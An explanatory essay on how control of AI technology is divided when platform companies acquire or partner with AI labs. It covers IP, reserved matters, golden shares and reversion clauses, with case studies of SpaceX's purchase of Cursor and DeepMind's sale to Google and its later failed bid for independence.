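# Who controls the technology when a platform company acquires an AI lab: intellectual property, founder retention and mission protection

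## What a platform company acquires when it buys an AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Few labs can pay for their own growth, and many have turned to platform companies. A platform company is a large technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, that owns the computing power and the products through which AI reaches users. Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014. Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019 without buying it, and their contracts address many of the questions that ownership would settle. In either kind of deal, the parties have to agree on who decides what happens to the models, the research and the people.

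When one company buys another outright, the buyer by default has the legal right to decide how the technology is used. Founders who want different terms have to get them in writing before they sell, and someone must be able to enforce them years later. The value of those terms depends on what the buyer acquires, which is less obvious with an AI lab than with a factory.

### The parts of a lab

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes months of work on thousands of chips, but they fit on a few storage drives, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Weights pass easily to a buyer, as does the code that prepares data, trains models and serves them to users. Both fall under intellectual property (IP), the legally protected rights in technology, which for a lab mainly means weights, code, patents and trade secrets. Lawyers still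 disagree over whether copyright covers numbers produced by a training run, so labs protect their weights mostly by keeping them secret.

Research know-how is harder to hand over. It consists of unpublished knowledge of how to build models, including which mixtures of data work, which training runs failed and why. Only part of this is in documents. The buyer gets those documents and the right to sue former employees who disclose trade secrets, but it cannot buy the researchers' memory or judgement. Employment contracts continue when the company changes hands, but staff can resign at any time, and California, where many American labs have their offices, does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

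A lab's data passes to the buyer, but privacy law and the lab's promises to its users still apply. Contracts for rented computing power stay with the lab unless the supplier has kept a right to end them when the owner changes. The same is true of contracts that let a lab or an AI product company use another company's models.

In *The company is not the capability*, Obhan and Chimni advise lawyers to map all these components before a deal, because buying the legal entity may not secure the continuing ability to develop and sell the AI. One of their examples is the coding startup Windsurf, whose leaders went to Google while another firm bought the company. A platform company already has chips, money and customers, so not all the components matter equally to it. It most often lacks people who know how to build the next model, and those people, unlike the lab's other assets, can choose to leave.

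### Who decides after a share purchase

Once a platform company owns all of a lab's shares, it alone elects the directors, and founders who have sold their shares no longer have a vote. The directors appoint the senior officers and approve the budget, and the officers direct the staff, so the parent indirectly controls how the lab is run.

The parent also owns the inventions that the lab's staff make in their jobs after the sale, including those of founders who stay on. English law gives an employer the inventions that employees make in the course of their normal duties. In the United States, patent rights initially belong to the inventor, so technology companies have employees sign them over in advance.

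The parent also holds residual control, the right to decide anything a contract does not cover. This matters more in AI than in most industries because the hardest disputes are usually about models that did not exist when the parties signed.

After a sale, a founder keeps only the control that a contract or the law provides. Contracts usually do this through reserved matters, which are decisions the owner agrees not to take without the consent of a named person or body. For instance, a sale agreement could require the founders' consent before the parent licenses a model to a military customer. The law gives founders little control. A competition authority can attach conditions to its approval of a merger, but it does so to protect competition. Employment law may protect a founder's pay and notice period, but the parent can still overrule the founder on everything else.

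Ownership, licensing and management are often confused in discussions of acquired labs. The owner of a technology can sell it, license it and keep others from using it. A licensee can only use it, within the licence's limits of time and purpose, and if the licence is non-exclusive, the owner can grant the same permission to a rival. Managers choose projects, hire researchers and decide when a model is ready, but the manager of a wholly owned subsidiary answers to a board that the parent appoints and can replace. When founders stay on as managers after a sale, as they often do, outsiders describe the lab as independent, though that independence lasts only as long as the parent finds it useful.

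A licence can be more valuable than it sounds, because a licensee with a copy of the weights, the right to modify them and its own data centres can keep using the model without the lab's help, at least until it is out of date.

The four common forms of deal divide these rights differently. The table gives the usual position, which the parties can alter by contract.

| Form of deal | Who holds the IP | Who can block a decision |
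|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | The lab, which is now a subsidiary of the parent | The parent, through the directors it appoints; founders only on reserved matters |
| Asset purchase | The buyer, for the items on the list; the seller keeps the rest | The buyer for what it bought; the seller's board for what it kept |
| Minority investment with a licence | The lab; the investor has a right to use some of it | The lab's board; the investor only where its contract requires its consent |
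| Licence-and-hire | The startup; the platform company has a licence | Each company for its own business; the startup cannot stop uses that the licence allows |

In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses which assets to acquire and can leave unwanted debts and lawsuits behind, but it may need consent from suppliers and customers to take over their contracts. In a share purchase, the buyer acquires the whole company, including its liabilities. In a licence-and-hire deal, a company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the startup, which keeps its IP but loses many of the people who understood it.

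The right-hand column covers only legal power. A minority investor with no veto can still make a decision very expensive for the lab if it also supplies most of the lab's computing power.

### Why labs sell and why platform companies pay

Only a few companies can buy enough chips to train a leading model, and running it for millions of users takes even more. A lab can raise the money from investors, rent the chips, or get them in exchange for a licence to its technology. It gets the most computing power by selling itself, but it also gives up the most control that way.

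SpaceX's purchase of Cursor in 2026 shows how closely a computing contract can be tied to an acquisition. Programmers use Cursor to direct AI agents that write code, and its maker, the startup Anysphere, had begun training its own models. SpaceX is Elon Musk's rocket company, whose AI unit makes the Grok models. The two companies signed a computing contract on 19 April, and on the same day Anysphere granted SpaceX an exclusive option to buy the whole company, according to the merger agreement of 16 June in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* reports that SpaceX could either buy Anysphere for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the joint work.

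The merger agreement kept the purchase tied to the computing contract. SpaceX would have owed Anysphere $4 billion if competition law had stopped the deal, and $10 billion if Anysphere had ended it because SpaceX broke the agreement or failed to close. In either case, the parties would have treated 85% of the fee as deferred payment for Anysphere's services under the computing contract. When the purchase closed on 14 August, Cursor (2026) told its customers that it expected to gain access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world and, as a result, stronger models that cost less to run.

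Musk told Cursor's staff on the day the deal closed that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. SpaceX presented the deal as a way to compete more directly with Anthropic and OpenAI, the trade publication Verdict reported. Cursor also had paying customers, and it brought SpaceX $608 million of revenue between the closing and the end of September, according to SpaceX accounts cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). At that pace the price equals about thirteen years of sales, so SpaceX was paying for growth and for help with its models as well as for the existing business.

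A buyer may also want to keep a lab away from the buyer's rivals. After signing, Anysphere could not discuss a sale, or even a licence of any important piece of its IP, with anyone else.

### How Cursor became Grok Build

Cursor was more a product company than a frontier lab, and the published agreement gives its founders no say over how its technology is used later. The deal is therefore a good example of the default rule with little to limit it.

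SpaceX created a shell company, X67 Inc., and merged it into Anysphere, which survived as a wholly owned subsidiary. Deal lawyers like this structure because the company that owns the IP and signed the contracts remains the same legal entity. Holders of a majority of Anysphere's votes could approve the merger. Shareholders who objected could ask for a valuation of their shares under Delaware law, which might have brought them more money but would not have given them influence over the product.

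Under the agreement that SpaceX filed, Anysphere's directors and officers had to resign at closing, and the shell's directors and officers replaced them. The agreement let SpaceX decide whether those who resigned would still run the product. Anysphere's charter and bylaws stayed in force, but SpaceX and the board it chose could now amend them. Anysphere also gave assurances that its staff had assigned their rights in its technology to the company and that, apart from any exceptions in an unpublished schedule, there were no restrictions on the technology's disclosure, use, licensing or transfer. A lab with a binding limit on military use would have had to list that limit as an exception to give the second assurance.

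SpaceX had some influence over Anysphere before it owned the company. Between signing and closing, Anysphere needed SpaceX's consent to enter a new line of business, grant an exclusive licence to its IP, or hire anyone on a base salary above $500,000. SpaceX could not unreasonably refuse consent on these reserved matters, and it was treated as having consented if it did not respond within five business days. SpaceX also accepted a few restrictions on itself for the same period, including a ban on cash dividends.

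SpaceX promised a year of comparable pay and benefits to Cursor employees who stayed, but it had no obligation to keep anyone employed. It converted their unvested share awards into awards of SpaceX stock. Unvested shares pass to employees gradually, and those who leave early lose the rest, so the awards gave people a reason to stay. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *SpaceX完成600亿美元收购Cursor合并生效* (2026) that the converted awards covered about 29 million stock units and 44 million options.

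For founders, the agreement's weakest point is enforcement. Apart from the companies themselves, few other parties have rights under it. Former shareholders can claim the price for their shares, and former directors, officers and staff can claim protection against lawsuits over their past work, but employees cannot sue over the promise about pay. After closing, even formal notices to Anysphere go to SpaceX's address. If SpaceX broke some other promise in the agreement, the only company left to complain would be one that SpaceX owns. SpaceX left certain schedules and exhibits out of the filing, so the founders may have better terms in side agreements.

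SpaceX retired the Cursor name on 30 November 2026, less than four months after closing, and renamed the product Grok Build. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) notes that the product kept the agent harness that had made it popular, which is the software that lets a model carry out long tasks with tools. SpaceX also put that harness inside its own terminal-based coding tool, according to *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026). As the owner, SpaceX could do this without first checking whether a licence covered it, which an outside licensee would have had to do.

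SpaceX could not buy the goodwill of Cursor's suppliers. Ehsan (2026) observed in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about whose model they used. After the purchase, OpenAI, now a direct competitor of Cursor's owner, announced that it would cut off access to its models on 12 November. It later postponed the cutoff without setting a new date, AlternativeTo reported, while models from Anthropic and Google remained available. The merger agreement had largely left this risk with SpaceX, because its definition of serious harm to Anysphere's business excludes damage that the deal itself does to relations with suppliers and "model partners".

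### What each side can fairly ask for

The buyer has a strong case for full control. The directors of a listed company have duties to it and its shareholders, and SpaceX issued about 389 million new shares to pay for Cursor. Directors would struggle to justify a purchase on that scale if the sellers could then forbid the company to use what it had bought. The parent also bears the losses when a product fails and the damage to its reputation when a product does harm. Sellers who have already been paid can also use a veto as leverage in disputes over budgets or bonuses, whatever its original purpose.

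Founders also have a reasonable case for limiting how the buyer uses the technology. They may have recruited researchers by promising that the work would never be used for weapons or surveillance, and those researchers may have accepted lower pay because of it. DeepMind's founders sought such limits when they sold to Google. Founders can also argue that the price reflects what the technology does when it is sold, while the uses they fear may depend on models that are years away.

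These positions are easier to reconcile when the limit is narrow. A ban on one named use costs the buyer little beyond the profit from that use. A general right to stop anything the founders consider unsafe would give the founders a large share of residual control, so a buyer will either refuse it or pay much less.

The terms depend a good deal on timing. Founders have the most bargaining power while they can still walk away, and a lab that needs chips may give up that freedom well before the sale. Cursor gave it up on 19 April, when it granted SpaceX the option along with the computing contract, almost four months before SpaceX owned the company.

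## Contract terms that limit the parent's control of core technology

Founders who still have bargaining power can choose from contract terms that lawyers mostly developed for other industries. The terms differ in what they forbid, who can enforce them and how easily a parent can get around them. The best-documented attempt to use such terms in the sale of an AI lab is that of DeepMind's founders, who obtained at least two promises about the use of their technology before they sold to Google in 2014.

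### The tools and how a parent can get round them

Reserved matters, the decisions that the parent cannot take without someone else's consent, are the most familiar tool. In English law, listing them in the lab's articles of association (its internal constitution) hardly protects a founder who has sold every share, because a parent that owns all the shares can rewrite the articles, including any provision that the company has tried to entrench. A separate contract with the founders is safer, since the parent needs their agreement to change it. Damages for breach of that contract are little use to a founder who objects to a military sale, for example, because the founder usually loses no money by it. The founder needs an injunction (a court order to stop the sale) and has to learn of the plan in time to ask for one.

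A parent can also get around reserved matters without breaching the contract. If the founders' consent rights end when their employment does, the parent can remove those rights by dismissing them. If the contract binds only the lab, the parent can give the work to another subsidiary. The parent also sets the lab's budget and may cut it if the founders refuse consent too often.

A stronger arrangement prevents the parent from owning the IP. Before the sale, the founders transfer the weights, code and patents to a separate company that a trust or foundation owns, and this company licenses them to the business that the parent buys. Any use outside the licence then needs a new agreement with the IP company's directors. This protection weakens as the models become outdated, which happens quickly. The researchers now work for the parent's subsidiary, which by default owns whatever they invent,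 so the IP company gets nothing new unless the contract also assigns future inventions to it. Few buyers would agree to that term, because they would be paying for research they would never own. Without it, the parent can have the same researchers train a successor on its own chips, and within a few years it may not need the licence.

Founders may settle for a licence back, which lets them go on using technology that the parent now owns. An ordinary licence back stops the parent from suing the founders for using their old work, for example in a new company, but places no other limits on the parent. An exclusive licence for one field, such as medical research, also bars everyone else, including the parent, from using the technology in that field. Either licence may be of little use. The parent can insist that it cover only the technology as it stood on the day of the sale, and founders cannot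 use their rights without both a copy of the weights and the chips to run them.

Under a reversion clause, the rights return to the sellers if the parent breaks its promises. This seems to be the harshest sanction available, but it is hard to enforce. Someone outside the corporate group must receive the rights, because the parent now owns the lab. That person must then prove the breach, mostly from records that the parent keeps. The parent can fix the breach within a grace period, if the contract allows one, or argue in an English court that the clause is a penalty, meaning that the loss it imposes is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Founders who win will still get back less than they sold, because engineers will remember what they have learned even if a court orders the parent to delete the weights. The two sides are also likely to fight over whether later models count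 as the same technology.

A golden share is a single share that gives its holder a veto over stated decisions. British governments kept golden shares in some of the companies they privatised in the 1980s, including Rolls-Royce. In an AI lab, the holder could be a foundation, which would remain after the founders had left. A golden share also limits the parent's power to change the articles, because the parent no longer owns every share and normally cannot remove the rights of a special class without the holder's consent. But unless the veto covers transfers of staff and technology, the parent can move both to a sister company, where the veto does not apply.

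Code escrow comes from software licensing, where a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Founders could use escrow to ensure that a copy of the model weights exists if a reversion clause or a licence back ever gives them the right to it. Escrow does not restrict the parent's own use of the weights. The agent usually does not settle disputes, so if the parent objects to a release, the agent waits for a court or an arbitrator to decide. The parent can also fail to deposit new versions, or deposit weights without the code needed to run them. For the most capable models, the extra copy is also a security risk because thieves could steal it.

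The simplest term to write is a ban on a named use, such as a promise by the parent not to put the lab's technology into weapons. Whoever signed the contract with the parent can enforce the ban. Parents mostly evade these bans through the way terms are defined. A ban on weapons may not cover a model that sorts drone footage for human analysts, or a cloud contract under which a defence ministry runs the model on tasks the parent never sees. A ban that covers only the lab's own technology weakens as the parent merges teams and code, until nobody can tell which parts of a product came from the lab. Military contracts are also often secret, so the founders may never find out about a breach.

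These terms work better together. An outside foundation with a golden share can enforce a ban on named uses, and escrow makes a reversion clause more credible. But each added term takes away part of what the buyer is paying for, so the number founders can get depends mainly on who else is bidding.

### The bidding for DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Accounts differ on how badly they needed a buyer. In *DeepMind and Google* (1843 magazine, March 2019), the journalist Hal Hodson wrote that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had outlined a plan to fund research by designing games. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes growing money troubles. By late 2012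 Peter Thiel, the first major investor, had declined to put in more, and Hassabis disliked how much time fundraising took. Both accounts may be right, since a lab can have enough cash for the coming year but no way to pay for the computing power it will need later.

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012. The founders required that the buyer not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. Google accepted both conditions, but Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook would not, although he offered the founders a bigger payout.

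Elon Musk, who had invested $5 million in DeepMind, tried to stop the sale. According to his biographer Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk and the investor Luke Nosek began raising money for a rival offer at the end of 2013. The two men called Hassabis on Skype, and Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page. Parmy Olson, who wrote a book about DeepMind and OpenAI, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that Musk offered to pay in Tesla stock and the founders turned him down.

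Facebook's bid probably gave the founders more bargaining power than Musk's did. Facebook had the money, so Google had to assume it could lose the lab. The *Book review* notes that it looked doubtful whether Musk could raise enough, and reports conflicting accounts of whether Musk or Google had promised DeepMind more autonomy.

It is harder to say how much the founders gave up for their conditions. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who took no part in the negotiations, told The Guardian in January 2017 that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind chose it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. The *Book review* gives more weight to Google's believable promise of computing power, and adds that Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. If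 so, the founders might have preferred Google even without the conditions, and the higher payout they refused does not show how much they valued those conditions.

Google announced the purchase in January 2014. The Guardian gives a reported price of £400 million, about $660 million at the exchange rate of the time. Metz and colleagues give a similar figure of $650 million, while Hodson gives $600 million.

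### What Google promised

A leak first revealed that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported the agreement on 26 January, the day DeepMind's sale became public. The companies did not confirm it at the time, but senior people at DeepMind later did.

As Metz and colleagues describe it, the promise on weapons banned any military use of DeepMind's technology, which would also rule out logistics and intelligence work for an army. They do not mention surveillance, but some later accounts of the sale say that the promise covered it too. The difference matters because a ban on military use alone would not prevent sales of surveillance systems to police forces and border agencies. Google and DeepMind have not published the sale agreement, so its exact wording, any exceptions and who could enforce it are unknown.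 According to a former employee's essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Google has since signed a contract with the Pentagon that has no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Five years after the sale, Hodson reported that the promise of a board was based on a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which DeepMind and Google had signed in the year before the acquisition. The agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London, was part of an arrangement to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's IP. It gave control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, to a panel called the Ethics Board.

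In the terms used above, this is a reserved matter with the Ethics Board as the key holder, though its power over the technology seems to begin only when AGI arrives. Google would own DeepMind and everything it made, but would need the Ethics Board's agreement to decide what happened to AGI.

The text of the agreement is unpublished, and the account of it rests on anonymous sources. One person familiar with the transaction said the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable technology. Another, close to both companies, said all three founders sat on the board. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but the article does not indicate that any others had seen the agreement. Hassabis declined to be interviewed. DeepMind did not deny that the agreement existed, but it would not answer detailed questions about it and said only that ethics oversight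 had been "a priority for us from the earliest days". The account is good evidence that there was a contract of this kind, but much weaker evidence about what its clauses would do in a dispute, partly because a source who thinks well of an agreement may describe it as stronger than a court would find it.

The drafters had little precedent to guide them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told The Guardian that he could think of no other case in which a small group had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to make sure the buyer used the group's inventions ethically and safely.

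### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's ethics board met for the first time on 14 August 2015, Metz and colleagues report, more than eighteen months after the sale. The members gathered in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended, along with Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others. This list comes from Isaacson, who calls the body a "safety council" and writes that it never met again. (Isaacson's narrative also seems to place the meeting before May 2015. Metz and colleagues give an exact date and cite three people familiar with the meeting, so theirs is probably the better guide.)

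The members' interests explain much of the failure. Musk had tried to keep DeepMind out of Google's hands, and he left the meeting convinced that the council was a sham. Within weeks he was discussing a new lab with Sam Altman, who then ran a startup incubator, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI, a competitor that Hoffman also backed. The *Book review* quotes a passage in which Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because Musk and Hoffman had accepted a good-faith invitation, listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross him".

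A board of outsiders needs members who understand AI and can stand up to a company as large as Google. In 2015, many such people were investing in the field or thinking of entering it. The founders could have asked members to agree not to compete, or picked people with no stake in the industry, but the published accounts do not mention any such rules. They also do not describe any decision the board could make, or report that Musk could vote on the plans DeepMind presented at SpaceX.

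The sources do not show that the group at SpaceX was the Ethics Board in the Review Agreement. Metz and colleagues come closest to showing this. They call the group DeepMind's ethics board and say that the founders had insisted on it to prevent harm after the sale, which would make it the board that Google had promised. But they do not mention the Review Agreement, and Hodson does not mention SpaceX. In Isaacson's version, Page agreed to create a council with Musk as a member, which sounds more like an informal advisory group than a panel with contractual power over AGI.

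Hassabis's remarks make it less likely that the council that met at SpaceX and DeepMind's ethics board were the same body. In January 2016, five months after the SpaceX meeting, he told The Guardian that DeepMind had convened its ethics board and that it was "progressing very well". He called it an internal board whose main purpose so far was to educate its members. *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and a separate external board that Hassabis hoped to set up with other companies. If the council at SpaceX met only once, Hassabis probably meant a different group, or the same one with new members. DeepMind has never said who sat on the internal board, so outsiders cannot tell whether it held the powers in the Review Agreement.

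### How well the agreement would hold

The reported agreement depends first on someone deciding that AGI exists. Hodson gives no definition from the contract and does not say who decides. If Google decides, it can delay indefinitely, since labs improve their models step by step and experts disagree about where AGI begins. If the Ethics Board decides, it can take Google's most valuable technology by declaring that AGI exists, and Google's lawyers seem unlikely to have accepted this without an objective test. Any such test would date from 2013, when DeepMind was demonstrating a system that played Atari games, and may fit current models badly. Microsoft and OpenAI later had similar trouble with a licence whose terms depended on AGI.

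By the time anyone declares that AGI has arrived, earlier versions of the same technology will be running in Google's data centres and products, and Google's engineers will know how it works. The board would then have to make Google withdraw or restrict systems it already uses, which is much harder than refusing permission at the start.

The founders' reported seats on the board gave it members who understood the technology and had wanted the limits enough to bargain for them. But Google employed the founders and could dismiss them. Metz and colleagues report that the founders had asked for an independent board, but a board that included all three of them could at best be independent of Google, and certainly not of DeepMind. Founders who had spent their careers trying to build AGI might well stop Google from misusing it, but they would find it harder to rule that their own lab should not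 build or release it. Hodson does not give the size of the board, so it is unclear whether the founders could outvote the other members. He also does not say what happens to the seat of a founder who leaves.

A third weakness is that the board's control seems to cover only AGI. Hodson describes the arrangement first as a bar on Google taking DeepMind's IP unilaterally and then as a transfer of control over core AGI technology. The second, narrower description fits later events better. In 2017 DeepMind was already billing other companies in Google's group for its services, for a total of £54 million that year. In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind Health, which made an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It told Hodson that "we all agreed" on the merger, which would satisfy a bar on unilateral action, but DeepMind's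 agreement means little when Google owns it. If the only binding protection begins with AGI, Google can use everything DeepMind builds before then, including every product it has made so far.

The most serious doubt is about who can change the contract. Hodson names two parties, Google and DeepMind, which were independent companies with opposing interests when they signed. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind and could choose its directors, so the same people could in effect approve an amendment on both sides or cancel the agreement. The founders could prevent this if they had also signed as individuals. A 1999 English statute also lets someone who is not a party to a contract enforce a term meant to benefit them, and the parties cannot always remove that right without that person's consent. But the parties can exclude these rights in the contract, and commercial lawyers often do. An independent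 trustee as a third signatory would have been a simpler safeguard. Hodson does not report one, though the source's confidence in the agreement's legal force may come from a term of this kind that the article leaves out.

Secrecy makes all of these weaknesses worse, because hospitals, governments and most of DeepMind's own staff could not complain about a breach of terms they had never seen. DeepMind's managers do not seem to have thought the agreement was enough. They spent years asking for an independent legal structure until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

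## DeepMind's attempt to win independence from Google after the sale

DeepMind's founders reopened the question of who should control the company in 2015, within two years of selling it to Google. They had already given up their shares, so they were asking Google to hand back part of what it had bought. The fullest account of the talks is in Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026). Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, so the book may give DeepMind's side more fully than Google's.

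### The offer of a place in Alphabet

In August 2015 Google announced a new parent company, Alphabet. Google kept search, advertising, Android and YouTube, while several of its more speculative ventures became separate subsidiaries with their own chief executives. Larry Page became chief executive of Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai became chief executive of Google. DeepMind could now leave Google and still be part of Alphabet, and Mallaby reports that Alphabet offered to spin it out. The spun-out company would have a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent directors.

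Neither company can outvote the other on a board like this without support from the outside directors, so control depends heavily on who picks those directors and who can replace them. It also depends on who owns the shares. If Alphabet had kept all of them, it could have dismissed the other six directors by a simple majority vote, unless a golden share or a separate contract prevented it.

By 2016 DeepMind and Google had a term sheet, a short summary of a deal's main points that lawyers later expand into contracts. Term sheets are usually not binding, and English courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement to agree, so Google could still withdraw.

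Pichai objected to the spin-out. In April 2016 he had told Alphabet's shareholders that computing was moving from a mobile-first to an AI-first world, and Google would have to rebuild its products. Page was a more natural ally for the founders. Hodson calls him the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss and notes that Page once said he had built Google solely to found an AI company. But Page ran the holding company, and Pichai was responsible for the products that would lose direct access to DeepMind.

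The negotiators then considered making only the research side independent. The applied staff, who turned research into features for Google, would stay with Google. This would have met Pichai's objection only if research and applied work could be kept apart, which is difficult in AI. WaveNet, for example, began as DeepMind research on generating speech, and about a year after publication it was producing voices for Google's Assistant. Google would have wanted a licence to whatever the research side invented next, and the two sides would have had to argue over the limits of that licence rather than over the board.

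### Project Mario and the global interest company

The campaign for independence was code-named Project Mario. In June 2017 the founders told DeepMind's staff they planned to turn the lab into a "global interest company", which would serve the world at large as well as its owners. They reasoned that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot excerpts.

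English law does not recognise the global interest company as a distinct type of company. The closest in name is the community interest company, which has its own regulator and is legally required to use its assets for the community. A global interest company would have been an ordinary company with similar limits written into its articles and contracts, and the strength of those limits would have depended on who could change them.

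Google redrafted the terms after the June announcement, so the founders had told their staff about a deal that was not final. Telling them may still have helped the founders, since Google would have to worry about how many researchers might leave if it refused the independence they expected. The announcement also put the founders' credibility at risk, because they could no longer drop the plan without explaining why to several hundred people.

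A new term sheet in 2018 included $15 billion of funding for DeepMind over ten years. That averaged $1.5 billion a year, more than twice the roughly $660 million that DeepMind lost in 2019. The length of the commitment mattered as much as the amount, because Google would have lost most of its power to overrule the lab by cutting its budget. But DeepMind would still have depended on one funder, and would have had to consider how to fund itself after the ten years well before they ended.

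This deal also collapsed. In December 2019 Pichai replaced Page as chief executive of Alphabet while continuing to run Google. DeepMind's founders could no longer appeal Pichai's decisions to Page, who had been sympathetic to them.

### The plan to walk away

While they negotiated, Hassabis and Suleyman prepared to leave Google. Mallaby writes that they planned to raise $5 billion for a new company limited by guarantee. Reid Hoffman, who had attended the SpaceX meeting in 2015, pledged $1 billion. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to let the lab go, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book.

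A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails, and the members usually elect the directors. Many British charities take this form. It would have protected the new lab against a takeover like Google's, since there would be no shares to buy, and the founders could have chosen members who cared about the mission.

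The same feature makes it hard to raise money. An investor in an ordinary startup gets shares that may become valuable, but Hoffman's billion would have been close to a gift unless the new company created a subsidiary that could pay investors a return. At DeepMind's 2019 rate of loss, $1 billion would have lasted about eighteen months and $5 billion about seven and a half years. In practice the money would have run out sooner, because DeepMind's losses were that low only after it billed other Alphabet companies for its services, and an independent lab would have lost most of that income. It would also have needed chips, probably rented from one of Google's competitors.

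The founders' employment and IP terms also made leaving legally risky. Unlike California, England enforces non-compete agreements that go no further than the employer's legitimate interests require, and its courts enforce them more readily against people who have sold a business. As leaders of the company, the founders also owed it a duty of loyalty. People in that position may plan a new venture, but they can break the duty by recruiting colleagues for it before they resign. If they do, an English court can order them and the new company to stop work long enough to cancel out the head start they gained.

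Google would have kept all the weights, code and patents. Former employees can use their general skill and experience in a new job but not trade secrets, and the two are often hard to tell apart in research know-how. A researcher who remembers that a training method failed will avoid it at the next lab without copying any files. The founders had good reason to expect a lawsuit. In February 2017 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber over secrets that a former engineer had allegedly taken, and a year later Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million. Even a weak case might have deterred funders from backing a lab that did not yet have its own technology.

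The founders never told Google that they might leave, but the plan still helped them negotiate, because having an alternative made it easier to turn down a poor offer. Google also had reason to worry about losing Hassabis, even without knowing about Hoffman's money. Hodson reported in 2019 that many of DeepMind's employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to the parent company, and that this gave him considerable power over his only shareholder. If he left, some of the world's best AI researchers might follow him or end up at Facebook or Apple.

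Silence also protected the founders. An open threat to leave would have given Google evidence for a claim of disloyalty and time to offer key researchers more money to stay. But without an open threat, the founders could not set a deadline, so Google could let the talks drag on with little harm to itself. Their leaving also became less believable each year they stayed.

### Google's case for keeping the lab

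Google had bought all of DeepMind at a price the founders accepted and had funded it ever since. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019. Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense after so much spending, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Under the 2018 terms, Google would have increased its funding for DeepMind while giving up control of it.

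Google had yet to see most of the return on that spending. DeepMind had improved battery life on Android phones, and in 2016 it announced that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by 40%. Some insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown, because Google had already been using algorithms for the same job. If they were right, Google had even more reason to keep the lab, since it would otherwise lose it before getting much back. Pichai also had a duty to think about competitors. Google expected AI to change search, so it could not comfortably leave its best researchers under a board it did not control.

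It is also unclear why the founders' preferred trustees would have been better guardians of AGI than Alphabet's directors. Both groups would have been small and not elected by the public, and the trustees, unlike the directors, would not have answered to shareholders.

The founders' best reply is that Google had encouraged them. It had promised an ethics board before the sale, and Alphabet itself had offered the spin-out. They could reasonably feel they were asking Google to finish what it had started, but an unfinished offer gave them almost no legal claim.

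The rising cost of training models later strengthened Google's case, because Google had cash that other labs lacked. Mallaby told Axios that he was surprised by how effectively Google and Hassabis had fought back against OpenAI. An independent DeepMind with $5 billion, or even $15 billion over ten years, would have had to look for much more money soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and might well have ended up in a partnership with another platform company.

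### How the talks ended

Google called off the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told the staff on a video call, and the Wall Street Journal made the news public on 21 May in a story by Parmy Olson. Suleyman had left DeepMind by then.

Hassabis also told the staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Executives have some practical advantages over outsiders as reviewers, because they know the company's plans and can stop a project without going to court. But they also work for the company whose decisions they review, and Google can replace them or dissolve the council at any time. If a DeepMind researcher and a Google product team disagreed about releasing a model, a council controlled by Google would settle the dispute.

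The Journal's report did not mention what happened to the Ethics Board that Google had agreed to before the sale. The Review Agreement may still be in force, since its main power was to take effect only once AGI was developed. If it is, it coexists with a council that already has authority over DeepMind's work, and Google and DeepMind have never explained how the board and the council would divide their responsibilities.

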